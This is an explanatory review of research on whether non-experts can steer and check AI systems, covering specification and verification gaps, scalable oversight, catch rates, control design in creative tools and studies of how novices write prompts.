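# Can non-experts steer and check AI systems?

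## What steering and checking involve, and what expertise they need

Human oversight of an AI system means keeping the system close to what people want and noticing when it goes wrong. People who could not have done the task themselves now do much of this work. For example, a marketing manager has 27 weeks of sales and advertising figures for a television company and asks an AI system for the model that best predicts sales. The system writes and runs a program but shows the manager only a short explanation. It compares two statistical methods, linear regression (which assumes straight-line relationships) and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). It fits both to 80% of the data, tests them on the remaining 20%, and finds that the random forest predicts better, with a mean squared error of about 133,936,095.

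The case comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* by Virk and Liu (2025), who showed explanations like this one to marketing and sales staff and found that the staff often missed serious flaws. Eighteen of 26 such professionals told the researchers they analyse data with tools like ChatGPT daily or weekly.

The error figure is the average of the squared misses, so a typical miss is roughly its square root, about 11,600 in whatever unit the sales column uses. That would be tolerable on weekly sales of 300,000 but not on 20,000. The manager knows the sales, so could quickly judge whether the error is acceptable once someone mentioned the square root. Other doubts require some knowledge of statistics. The model was tested on a fifth of the 27 weeks, and five or six weeks is very little to test on. The program also picked those weeks at random, so the model had probably learned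 from later weeks than some of those it was predicting. Still other doubts require marketing experience, such as knowing not to treat December as an ordinary month.

Steering means changing what an AI system does to bring it closer to what the person wants. The manager steers by asking for a forecast that treats holiday weeks separately. Checking means judging whether what the system did or said is right and acceptable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight similarly, as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risks. They point out that intervening requires both the understanding to see when to act and the control to do it. For example, a manager might check the forecast and spot the holiday problem but be unable to steer the system to fix it.

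Steering and checking work differently with AI than with older software. In a drawing program, the user picks operations one at a time and sees what each does. With AI, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system, as Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) observe in *Interactive AI Alignment*. Someone who asks for a to-do app may then have to steer by choosing its features and programming libraries, and check whether the finished code works. The position paper *SPEAR* (2026) applies the same division to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

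### Domain expertise and operating skill

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject that the work is about, such as medicine or statistics. Operating skill is knowledge of how to instruct, constrain and test an AI system. A cardiologist who types a six-word question and takes the first reply has domain expertise but little operating skill. A programmer who cannot read an electrocardiogram lacks that expertise, but shows operating skill by asking the question in three different wordings and comparing the replies. A "non-expert" (or "layperson") is someone who lacks the expertise that a particular task requires, so the cardiologist is a non-expert when the task is to work with a database.

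*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that being good at a task and being good at using AI for it are partly separate abilities. The study analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models, and estimated each person's ability in both conditions. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, where 1 would mean that ability without AI fully predicts ability with it. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a firmer estimate, the correlation was 0.64, so the two abilities may well overlap more than the first figure suggests. Even in this group, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability without it. People whose prompts took account of what the AI could and could not know tended to do better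 with it, but there was no clear evidence that they did better alone.

Doctors are likely to have domain expertise without much skill in operating AI systems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through difficult case descriptions, some with access to GPT-4 and others with only the usual reference works. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Clumsy prompting may explain why the physicians did not do better with GPT-4, but the trial did not test this. They may equally have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

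In a trial in Pakistan, a team at LUMS, a university in Lahore, tested 58 physicians who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Those who worked with GPT-4o averaged 71%, against 43% for those who used conventional online resources. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial measures how much the model helps trained doctors, not how much the training helps. Comparing the results with those of the earlier trial doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because the doctors and the setting were different.

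On some tasks, neither kind of knowledge seems to make much difference. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) grouped 85 people by their knowledge of home energy use and of AI, and asked them to find five changes that would cut a household's bills with GPT-4o's help. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), and chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. However, the participants had rated their own knowledge, and most left the analysis to the model. Expertise can't affect the results if people don't use it. For example, in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), three of eight experts scored zero on understanding their own analysis after leaving most of it to an agent.

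### The specification gap and the verification gap

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two places where a person's supervision of a capable system breaks down. The specification gap is the difference between what a person wants and what they manage to tell the system. The marketing manager's request had this gap from the start, since the "best" model could mean the one with the smallest average miss or the one with the fewest disastrous weeks. The verification gap is the difference between what a system produces and what the person can check. Lack of expertise opens both gaps, but Zhou and colleagues stress that lack of time and attention does too. For example, a senior engineer who has ten minutes to review four thousand lines of new code also has a verification gap.

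One medical trial lets us estimate how much is lost in steering and how much in checking. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of an illness and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do. Given the full text of a description, the three language models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the same cases to the models in their own words, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants included one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

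The drop from 95% to about 70% looks largely like a specification gap. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later. Some of the loss also came from models misreading what people wrote. The further drop, from about 70% to under 35%, is a verification gap. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so their lists were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home (mostly web searches and what they already knew), named a relevant condition more often than the people with an AI.

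### Two older lines of research

People outside the computing profession were instructing computers long before language models. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines end-user programming as programming for one's own purposes rather than to supply software to others. The definition depends on intent, not inexperience, so it covers both a teacher who builds a spreadsheet of grades and a professional developer who writes a throwaway tool to track down a bug. Ko and colleagues expected that by 2012 more than 55 million people in the United States would be using spreadsheets and databases at work, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. The larger figure, a projection by Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), counts everyone who uses such software and so might program, not only those who do. End users' mistakes can be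 expensive. Ko and colleagues mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one spreadsheet formula.

This research offers decades of experience with people who test and repair programs without a programmer's training. It mostly doesn't cover situations like the marketing manager's, because the owner of a faulty spreadsheet has usually written the formula and can click on the cell to see it.

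AI safety researchers study how to supervise systems that may outperform us on most of the skills relevant to a task, a problem that *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls scalable oversight. The supervision may consist of labels, scores or critiques, and the aim is to find methods that keep working after models pass human level.

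Sandwiching is a way to test such methods before that happens. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than a layperson and less capable than an expert. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model with no help from experts, and the expert graders come in only at the end, to judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with people who have no clinical training and must draw sound medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. (In their own first trial, which used exam and reading questions, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and their own unaided scores.)

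Training from human feedback uses many people's checks to steer a model. People rate or compare the model's answers, developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The standard version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training cannot correct faults that the raters cannot see, so those faults remain for everyone who later uses the system.

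### When oversight is meaningful

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement creates only an illusion of control, in which the overseers are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm. Steering and checking each count as meaningful only if they work better than a simple alternative.

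For steering, the alternative is to leave the system alone. Steering is meaningful if it moves the result towards what the person wants, compared with what the system would have produced anyway. This is harder to establish than it sounds, because a system that gives a different output each time will sometimes improve by luck. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, found a neat way to measure it. They split the shortfall in what a user gets into two parts:

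shortfall = (best imaginable result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user got)

Only the second bracket is about steering. To isolate steering, they showed a user a picture that an image generator had already made and asked the user to reproduce it with the same generator. The generator could make the picture, so any failure came from the steering.

Across ten image generators, users' fifth attempts were closer to the target than their first only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Vafa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the target or the resulting pictures. Given as many attempts as the users had, the model achieved 52% of their improvement with its best rewrite. About half of the users' apparent success at steering therefore came from having several attempts.

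The alternative to checking is deference, which means accepting an answer because the AI gave it, without judging it oneself. Deference can be hard to outperform. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4's own answers scored well above those of physicians who could use it.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether someone is checking at all. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 answers. An overseer who accepts everything ends up with the same 80% accuracy as one who corrects 8 of the 20 errors but also replaces 8 right answers with wrong ones.

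| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Errors caught and corrected | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 40% |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer notices. Two overseers with the same accuracy score can have different catch rates. But an overseer who rejected every answer would have a catch rate of 100%, so the catch rate has to be reported with the number of correct answers the overseer rejected.

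Let *p* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* the share of wrong answers the overseer catches, and *f* the share of right answers the overseer wrongly rejects. If the overseer replaces every caught error with a right answer and every wrongly rejected answer with a wrong one, checking raises accuracy only when *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *f* × *p*. With the AI at 80% and a catch rate of 40%, checking breaks even when the overseer wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers, as the second overseer does. This limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate. With the AI at 95% and the same catch rate, checking helps only if the overseer wrongly rejects less than about 2% of the right answers.

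What happens to a rejected answer also matters. If the second overseer sends all 16 doubtful answers to a specialist who gets them right, the final score is 88%, but half of the consultations turn out to be unnecessary. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for advertising slogans.

Real data show the same pattern, though the average obscures it. Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not ask it questions. On average, people with the advice outperformed both people without it and the AI. Yet nearly all of the gain came from following the AI when it was right, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. If the AI had erred more often, the gain would have been smaller even with equally skilled overseers. In the experiment where people could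 converse with the model, they improved even on questions the model could not answer alone, which deference cannot explain.

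## Choosing how finely to control the system

Anyone who steers an AI system has to decide how much of the work to direct. The marketing manager could ask for a sales forecast and leave everything else to the system. The manager could also choose between linear regression and a random forest, or even set the number of decision trees and how many weeks of data to hold back for testing. Each further choice gives the manager more control over the result, but also raises more questions that a marketing manager may be unable to answer.

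### Does finer control need more expertise?

The more finely people want to control a system, the more they generally have to know about the work it does. Finer control means more choices. Whoever makes a choice needs a reason to prefer one setting to another, and those reasons come from knowledge of the domain. Each step of this argument is roughly true but has exceptions, and these exceptions let non-experts gain some control without learning much about the domain.

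A tool can offer fine control without requiring many decisions if most of its settings have good defaults. Someone who brightens a photo, for example, doesn't also have to pick a compression method. Defaults fail in unusual cases, however. Testing a model on randomly picked rows is sensible for many tables, but the manager's rows were weeks, which have an order. To override that default, the manager would have had to know that it existed and why it didn't suit the data.

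Users don't always need to know in advance why they should choose a setting. They can try it if the tool shows its effect at once and lets them undo it. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) mentions novices who dragged a music generator's "temperature" slider, which sets how much its outputs vary, to both extremes to find out what the system could do. But users then have to judge the results. Most people can do this for typefaces and tunes by looking or listening, but a manager who switches between two forecasting methods sees two columns of plausible numbers and can't tell from them which method is better.

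The claim that the grounds are always domain knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. Many choices depend on taste or on the user's own circumstances. Only the sender can decide how warm a thank-you letter should be. The manager probably knows better than any statistician whether the company loses more by overestimating December's sales or by underestimating them. Statisticians call this choosing a loss function, and a manager would probably not attempt it if it were described that way.

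Weisz and colleagues sort the controls of generative systems into generic ones (such as the number of outputs), technology-specific ones (such as temperature) and domain-specific ones (such as the reading level of a text or the water solubility of a molecule). Most people can say how hard a text should be to read, but few outside chemistry have a view on solubility. A control therefore has to concern something the user already has an opinion about, not just the subject they are working on.

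A narrower version of the argument still holds. Finer control requires domain expertise when the default doesn't suit the case, the result doesn't show whether a setting was right, and the right setting depends on facts about the field rather than on what the user wants. The manager's randomly picked test weeks meet all three conditions.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

One apparent way around the problem is to break a big choice into small ones, and some systems, including the one Zhou and colleagues built, ask users a series of small questions about what they want. This is efficient because each yes-or-no answer halves the number of remaining variants. Ten answers are enough to pick one out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the user never has to compare more than two things at a time.

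Errors accumulate. If each of the ten answers independently has probability *e* of being wrong, all ten are right with probability (1 − *e*)¹⁰.

| Chance that each answer is wrong | All ten right | At most one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 91% |
| 10% | 35% | 74% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% |

To have a 90% chance of reaching exactly the right variant, the user would have to answer each question correctly about 99% of the time. Whether the variant has to be exactly right depends on the task. A poster with one wrong choice out of ten is usually still good, so the right-hand column is the relevant one there, but a dosing schedule with one wrong choice may be dangerous.

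It also matters why people answer wrongly. If the errors are slips, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%. This raises the chance of getting all ten answers right from 35% to 75%, but the user has to answer thirty questions. Repetition doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the question. If a user is certain of seven answers and guesses the other three, the chance of getting all ten right is one in eight, however simply the designer has worded the questions.

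That user would do better to say "I don't know." If the tool accepts that answer and falls back on defaults that each suit 80% of users, the chance that all three choices are right rises from 12.5% to about 51%, assuming the defaults fail independently. Small questions help only if the person can answer them, so a well-designed series lets people skip the ones they can't.

The calculation is too pessimistic for tools that show a draft after every answer, because the user may notice a mistake and go back. It also ignores that errors tend to cluster, since one misconception can spoil several answers. For a given error rate, clustering makes a set with no errors more likely than the table shows, but it also makes sets with many errors more likely.

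### What a control costs to learn

Even a control that a non-expert could master takes some effort to learn. In *Past, present, and future of user interface software tools*, Myers, Hudson and Pausch (2000) compared tools partly by their threshold, which is how hard a tool is to start using, and their ceiling, which is the most someone can do with it. The popcorn button on a microwave has a low threshold and a low ceiling, and a professional programming language is high on both.

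A chatbot has a very low threshold, since anyone who can write a message can start. Its ceiling is harder to determine because a system may be capable of much more than a particular person can get out of it, as the picture-copying test by Vafa and colleagues showed.

Between threshold and ceiling, designers hope for a gentle slope, where doing a little more requires learning only a little more. Spreadsheets come close at first. A beginner can type a list, then add up a column, then write a formula with a condition in it. The slope ends when the next task requires a macro, a small program in a language the user has never seen. An AI assistant can now write the macro, but the user is left with a program they can't read.

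Whether people learn to control a system more finely depends on what they expect to gain. Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* (2002) proposed an "attention investment" model of this decision, in which attention means concentration added up over time. A user weighs the *cost* of doing the work by hand, the *investment* needed to learn or set up something better, the *pay-off* in attention saved later, and the *risk* that the pay-off never comes or that the attempt makes things worse.

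Blackwell's example is a document with a repeated spelling mistake. The user can go through and correct each instance, which is dull but safe, or set up a search-and-replace, which may also change words it shouldn't. Let *n* be the number of mistakes, *m* the attention needed to fix one by hand, *I* the attention needed to set up the replacement, *r* the chance that it goes wrong, and *c* the cost of clearing up if it does. If a failure means doing the whole job by hand after all, the replacement is worth trying when

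(1 − *r*) × *n* × *m* > *I* + *r* × *c*

Take some invented figures: 5 seconds per correction, a minute to set up the replacement, a 20% risk, and two minutes of clearing up. The two sides balance at 21 mistakes. A user with bad memories of the feature, who puts the risk at 40%, would need 36. Both users are behaving sensibly given what they believe, and this is Blackwell's main point. People who stay up late to press "record" because they don't trust themselves to program the video recorder may be making a reasonable bet. The model explains their choice without assuming that they are incapable of programming. (Blackwell tested it only by simulating the spelling task, so it is better as a way of thinking about such decisions than as a source of predictions.)

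The model implies that non-experts are least likely to learn the controls that guard against errors they cannot see, because users act on the benefits and risks they notice. A botched search-and-replace usually leaves visible nonsense on the page, but a badly tested forecast looks like any other forecast. Learning how to choose test weeks would lead to fewer bad forecasts, but a manager who can't recognise a bad forecast will expect almost no benefit from learning it.

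### The case for difficult tools

Designers often treat a low threshold as obviously good. Sarkar (2023), in *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?*, calls this the "doctrine of simplicity" and argues that it artificially limits what software can do. The argument concerns "praxisware", Sarkar's term for software that people use intensively for years, often for a whole career, such as spreadsheets, Photoshop or programs for architects.

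Sarkar's best example is algebra. Mathematicians once wrote their statements as ordinary sentences, which any literate person could begin to follow. Symbolic notation took effort to learn, but it made possible manipulations that were hopeless in prose. Researchers who study typing methods have met the same problem, that an easier tool can limit what people eventually achieve with it. Some of them judge a method by how steeply people improve with practice rather than by how fast they are on the first day.

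Sarkar blames the market as well as habit for how much software is designed for the first day of use. Buyers form an opinion within minutes, so a product that rewards months of practice can lose to one that merely looks friendlier. Constant updates also discourage learning, because nobody knows whether a feature they learn today will work the same way next year. In Blackwell's terms, updates make the effort of learning a riskier investment. Researchers reinforce the bias toward first-time use by running single-session experiments and using standard questionnaires that count ease and low mental effort as merits.

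Sarkar instead proposes "negotiated complexity", where designers and long-term users agree on how complex a system should be, supported by proper teaching. Learning ahead of time can change the task itself. For example, someone who already knows how to write spreadsheet formulas lays out the data differently from the start.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and its evidence that ordinary people want to learn is fairly thin. Sarkar points to the millions who follow spreadsheet tutors on TikTok, but following a tutor isn't the same as practising. The argument also applies best to people who use a system regularly. A cardiologist who queries a database twice a year would never use a powerful query language enough to justify learning it, and avoiding that effort is a large part of why people turn to AI. Operating skill may be easier to justify learning, because people can use it in every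 field they work in.

### Feeling in control and getting the intended result

A control can make people feel in charge without bringing the result closer to what they want, or vice versa. Much of the research on creative tools measures only whether people feel in charge.

That is true of an influential early study, *Novice-AI music co-creation via AI-steering tools for deep generative models* (2020), in which Louie and four colleagues first watched people use a musical AI. It overwhelmed them by writing too much music and frustrated them by giving different output each time. The researchers then added tools that let people limit the AI to particular voices (only the bass, say), make its music more or less like an existing example, make it happier or sadder, or choose from several alternatives. Twenty-one participants reported more control, trust and understanding with these tools, and a stronger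 sense that the piece was theirs. Google's Magenta project, which published an account of the work, stresses that the tools let novices compose bit by bit. These findings concern the composers' experience and don't show whether the music was any better.

In *Expressive Communication*, Louie, Engel and Huang (2021) tested this with listeners. They asked 26 people, including designers, administrators and engineers, to make 15-second piano pieces that matched a picture card with three keywords. (The paper does not give their musical training.) With a "radio" interface, participants picked from complete pieces that a model generated at random, ten at a time. With a steering interface, they built the piece from three five-second chunks and could filter the options, for example for higher pitch or slower tempo.

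The steering interface made searching much more efficient, even without the filters. It offered ten options for the first chunk and five for each of the others. With one set of options at each stage, a composer could reach 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 different pieces after hearing 100 seconds of music. Listening to ten complete pieces takes 150 seconds and gives only ten possibilities. Splitting the choice into small questions works here because people can answer "which of these sounds more frightening?" by ear.

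Composers rated their control at 5.0 with steering and 2.58 without it, and their sense of ownership rose by a similar amount. But their ratings of how well the pieces expressed the card did not differ significantly (5.38 with steering and 4.96 without, p = 0.33). The 20 listeners compared how well each composer's two pieces expressed the card, without knowing which was steered. They favoured the steered pieces by an average of 0.31, on a scale where 1 meant a weak preference and 2 a strong one. That is a small effect, and the 520 ratings cover only 26 pairs of pieces.

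A second comparison kept the radio interface and replaced a weaker model with a better one. Listeners preferred the better model's pieces by 0.24, nearly as large a gain as from steering. But the composers' ratings of how much control they felt rose only slightly, from 2.32 to 2.64. Steering and the better model therefore had similar benefits for listeners but very different effects on how much control the composers felt. Someone relying on the composers' ratings of control would have badly underestimated the value of the better model.

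Steering also helped with only some feelings. The steered pieces did better than the best random ones for fear and conflict cards, but not for sad and curious cards. Louie and colleagues suggest this is because the model tended to produce coherent, melodic music, which made sadness easier to find by chance than fear. Each card went to only about five composers, so the pattern is tentative, but it makes sense that finer control helps most when people want something the system wouldn't have produced without it.

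Researchers still often ask users only about their experience with a system. *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* (2026) tested two AI composing tools with 98 novices, who found both easy to control. This suggests that novices can start using the tools easily, but usability ratings don't measure whether they got the music they had in mind.

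### Controls in the user's own words

Visual effects such as fire and fireworks often consist of thousands of moving particles. Artists shape them through settings such as "emission rate" and "velocity theta", but a director is more likely to ask for an angrier fire. *Elemental Alchemist* (Monteiro, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates between such requests and the settings. When a user types "make it playful", a language model (GPT-4o, now an old model) produces a panel of controls at three levels. The top level contains concepts such as vibrancy, the middle level contains attributes such as colour transition and burst pattern, and the bottom level contains the technical settings. Moving a control at any level also moves the connected controls at the other levels.

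The links between levels are weighted averages, and the language model sets the weights. In one of the paper's examples, vibrancy is 0.6 × colour saturation + 0.4 × opacity variation, with every value between 0 and 1. If saturation is 0.9 and opacity variation is 0.3, vibrancy is 0.66. When the user drags vibrancy up to 0.9, the tool scales up both components by the same factor until saturation reaches its maximum of 1, then raises opacity variation alone until it reaches 0.75. A moderate increase in vibrancy therefore more than doubles opacity variation.

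This is the drawback of naming controls in lay terms. The language model makes the expert's decisions when it sets the weights, and it may make them badly. A weighted average also ignores how settings interact. For example, the number of particles on screen is roughly the emission rate times how long each particle lasts, so doubling both gives about four times as many.

Ten people with no experience of visual effects tried the tool. They wrote 154 prompts, made 30 effects, and rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5. They used the middle level of control most. The concepts were too vague for precise work, and one participant liked a mid-level control because "it just better encapsulates the thing I'm trying to tune". Some participants typed prompts to get controls instead of results, such as a control for how often an effect sparkled. That seems sensible for non-experts, who can leave most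 settings alone and ask for finer control only where they dislike the result.

The five professionals in a separate study, who averaged 19 years of experience, asked to see weights and ranges, and to have curves for changing a setting over time. They also wanted locks, because later adjustments could too easily overwrite earlier ones. The novices mostly praised the simplicity, but the two groups' comments overlapped quite a lot. The professionals also liked seeing only the relevant settings, and one remarked that much of the time 90% of the parameters in such software don't matter. The novices sometimes wanted more explanation. One didn't know what "balance glow" meant, and another found it hard to say what would make a fire "more fiery".

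The two groups also did different tasks, and neither used another tool for comparison. In one task, the novices tried to reproduce a fountain from a video, so the study could have measured how closely their results matched the original. Monteiro and colleagues instead relied on participants' own ratings, which measured satisfaction and how much control people felt they had, but not whether they got what they intended.

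### Controls the user didn't think to ask for

Both kinds of control so far require the user or a designer to know what might need changing. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tried to find useful controls automatically. Their tool, which helps people revise short texts, first has a language model write 30 versions of the same text. It records the model's internal activity for each version as a long list of numbers, then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which the 30 lists differ most. Up to three of these directions become sliders. A second language model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and names the slider, for example "Formality" or "Urgency".

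Moving a slider changes the model's internal state as it writes each word:

new state = old state + (size of old state) × (slider position) × (direction)

The slider runs from −1.5 to +1.5, and zero leaves the text unchanged. The tool adds up the effects of multiple sliders.

Sixteen people revised texts both with the sliders and by typing instructions to the same model. All of them had experience with prompting, and 13 used AI for writing every day. They rated the sliders as less effort, with a median of 2 on a seven-point scale compared with 6 for typing, and took an average of 3.2 minutes per task instead of 5.7. Participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for them. One participant, who had struggled to describe how a storm scene should feel more uncomfortable, immediately took to a slider called "Dissonance".

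These results suggest that even practised users find it easier to recognise a good option than to think of one. But a slider marked "Vividness" may instead create a wish for vividness in someone who had been content with the draft. Participants wrote down their intentions before they saw the sliders, but Mallavarapu and Gu use those notes mainly to illustrate individual cases, so it is hard to tell how much of what participants wanted came from the sliders.

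Although the sliders took less effort, they did not clearly make participants feel more in control. Nine participants felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts, and eight preferred each method for their own writing. Steering almost doubled people's sense of control in the music experiment, but the alternative there was to pick from a random selection. Here the alternative was ordinary language, which lets people ask for anything. This experiment probably understates what the full tool offers, because the tool normally allows prompts alongside sliders and participants were told to rely on the sliders.

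The only evidence that people got the text they intended is their own ratings of success, which had a median of 6 out of 7 with both methods. No outside reader compared the texts. People were lukewarm about whether each slider changed only what its label described. Most of them checked the drafts using a view that highlighted the differences, which is feasible for a short message in one's own language.

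A more basic limit for non-experts outside writing is that the method builds sliders only from differences among the model's own answers. If all 30 versions of a forecast used randomly picked weeks for testing, the method would produce no slider for how to pick those weeks.

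## Telling the system what you want

Unlike a set of sliders, a chat box accepts any request, including ones its designers didn't plan for. People can use plain language instead of learning a tool's commands, but they still have to work out what to ask for and how much detail to give.

### The gulf of envisioning

Interface designers have long used the psychologist Donald Norman's terms "gulf of execution" and "gulf of evaluation". The first is the difficulty of getting a machine to do what the user wants, and the second is the difficulty of understanding what it did. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution but open a new "gulf of envisioning", the distance between a person's initial aim and a request that anticipates what the model can do with it.

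Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of asking a chatbot to "Write a toast for Taylor." The request is clear, and any chatbot will respond to it, but the person may want five minutes of warm, slightly funny remarks for a best friend's retirement party, ending with good wishes for the golf course. The person may not have worked out what the toast should contain, or which of those details the model could use (which the researchers call the capability gap). They may know what they want but not which words will produce it (the instruction gap). Or they may have no picture of a good toast to compare the draft with (the intentionality gap).

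People normally work out the details of what they want while doing the work. Someone who cuts a two-page report down to one page decides line by line what matters, and may only discover their priorities when there is room for just one of two paragraphs. Someone who asks a model for the summary has to judge the finished page without having made those decisions. The specification gap and the verification gap are therefore partly the same problem, because a person who never worked out what they wanted has little to check the result against.

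The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often each gap occurs. Its analysis fits the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, where many opening messages left out necessary symptoms. A vague request can be sensible if any decent toast will do.

### One request at three levels

Even people who know exactly what they want have to choose how much detail to give. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "abstraction matching" for finding the words and level of detail that reliably produce the intended action. In its example, a journalist has a spreadsheet of astronauts, with one column for each astronaut's total hours in space and another listing their missions, separated by commas. The journalist wants each astronaut's average mission length and could ask for it in at least three ways.

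| Request | What the system still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Calculate average mission length | Which columns to use and how to count missions |
| Divide each astronaut's hours in space by their number of missions | How to count missions in a cell that lists several |
| Divide the "Space Flight (hr)" column by the number of commas in the "Missions" column plus one | Almost nothing |

The top request would be enough for a human colleague. Liu and colleagues' system used Codex, an early code-writing model, to turn this request into a program that counted how often "STS" appeared in the missions column. STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so astronauts who had never flown on the shuttle got a blank cell, which is easy to notice. A wrong but plausible number is harder to notice. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle flight and one Soyuz flight, so the program would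 have given an average of 3,307 hours per mission instead of 1,653.5.

The bottom request works, but the journalist has to think of counting commas, which is a programmer's trick. The right level also depends on the system. A current model would probably count the missions correctly from the top request, so a user who had learned the comma trick would no longer need it.

Liu and colleagues tried to teach people the right level of detail by restating their requests. After writing a program, their system translated it back into short steps in plain English, which the user could edit and send again. The journalist would see that the system had divided hours by the count of "STS", and could replace that step. The restatement is meant to describe what the program did and also work as a new request. When the researchers fed restatements back into the system, the results matched the original output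 about 85% of the time.

Twenty-four people tried three spreadsheet tasks. Half saw restatements, and the other half had a form based on standard prompting advice, such as breaking the task into steps and specifying the type of output. Everyone completed every task, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. But after a failure, people who saw restatements went on to the next step from a partial answer 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group, apparently because they could tell which part was already right. When one participant asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, the restatement showed that the system had searched the "Host City" column, and the participant redirected it to "Winner".

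Seven of the 12 people who saw restatements also picked up vocabulary from them. The group said the restatements made them more confident, although they were no more successful than the other group. Fourteen of the 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers and only three had little or no experience, so the study is weak evidence about complete beginners. The tables had fewer than about 30 rows, few enough to check by eye.

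### Wrong words or missing information?

Other early studies found that people without AI training struggled to write requests. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched non-experts design prompts for a chatbot. Participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing systematically, and generalised too much from single successes and failures. They also expected the model to take instructions the way a person would. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), Babe, Nguyen and colleagues found similar difficulties among 120 beginning programmers, even though the problems were at the students' own level and software checked the resulting programs for them.

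Such failures may happen because people use words that the model misreads or because they leave out information it needs. A list of better terms would fix bad wording but wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what is missing.

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations on 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw examples of a function's inputs and correct outputs and described the function in words. A model wrote a program from the description alone, and the students learned whether it passed the tests. One task was to add up a grocery bill with tax. The exact total in one example was 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. One student described the calculation correctly but didn't mention rounding, so the program failed. The student then added a clumsy sentence about shortening the number to two decimal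 places, and the new program passed.

To test the effect of wording, Lucchetti and colleagues swapped terms for 12 programming concepts and reran the prompts on two newer models. Replacing students' casual terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results. Some swaps from standard to casual terms made the results worse, such as replacing "return" with "print" or "list" with "set", because "print" and "set" mean something else in programming.

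Missing information seemed to matter much more. The researchers listed the facts, or "clues", that a description of each problem needed. When a student's last prompt contained all of them, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% when any were missing. Students often got stuck in loops, editing the prompt and getting the same wrong results again. Three-quarters of the edits in these loops only reworked what the prompt already contained. In 33 of the 44 attempts that escaped a loop, the student had added a new clue or more detail.

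The difference between 86% and 40% probably overstates the effect of information, since the researchers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained. Better students may also include more clues and write more clearly. The wording experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the words. But it tested beginners' programming vocabulary, so it doesn't rule out wording problems in other fields.

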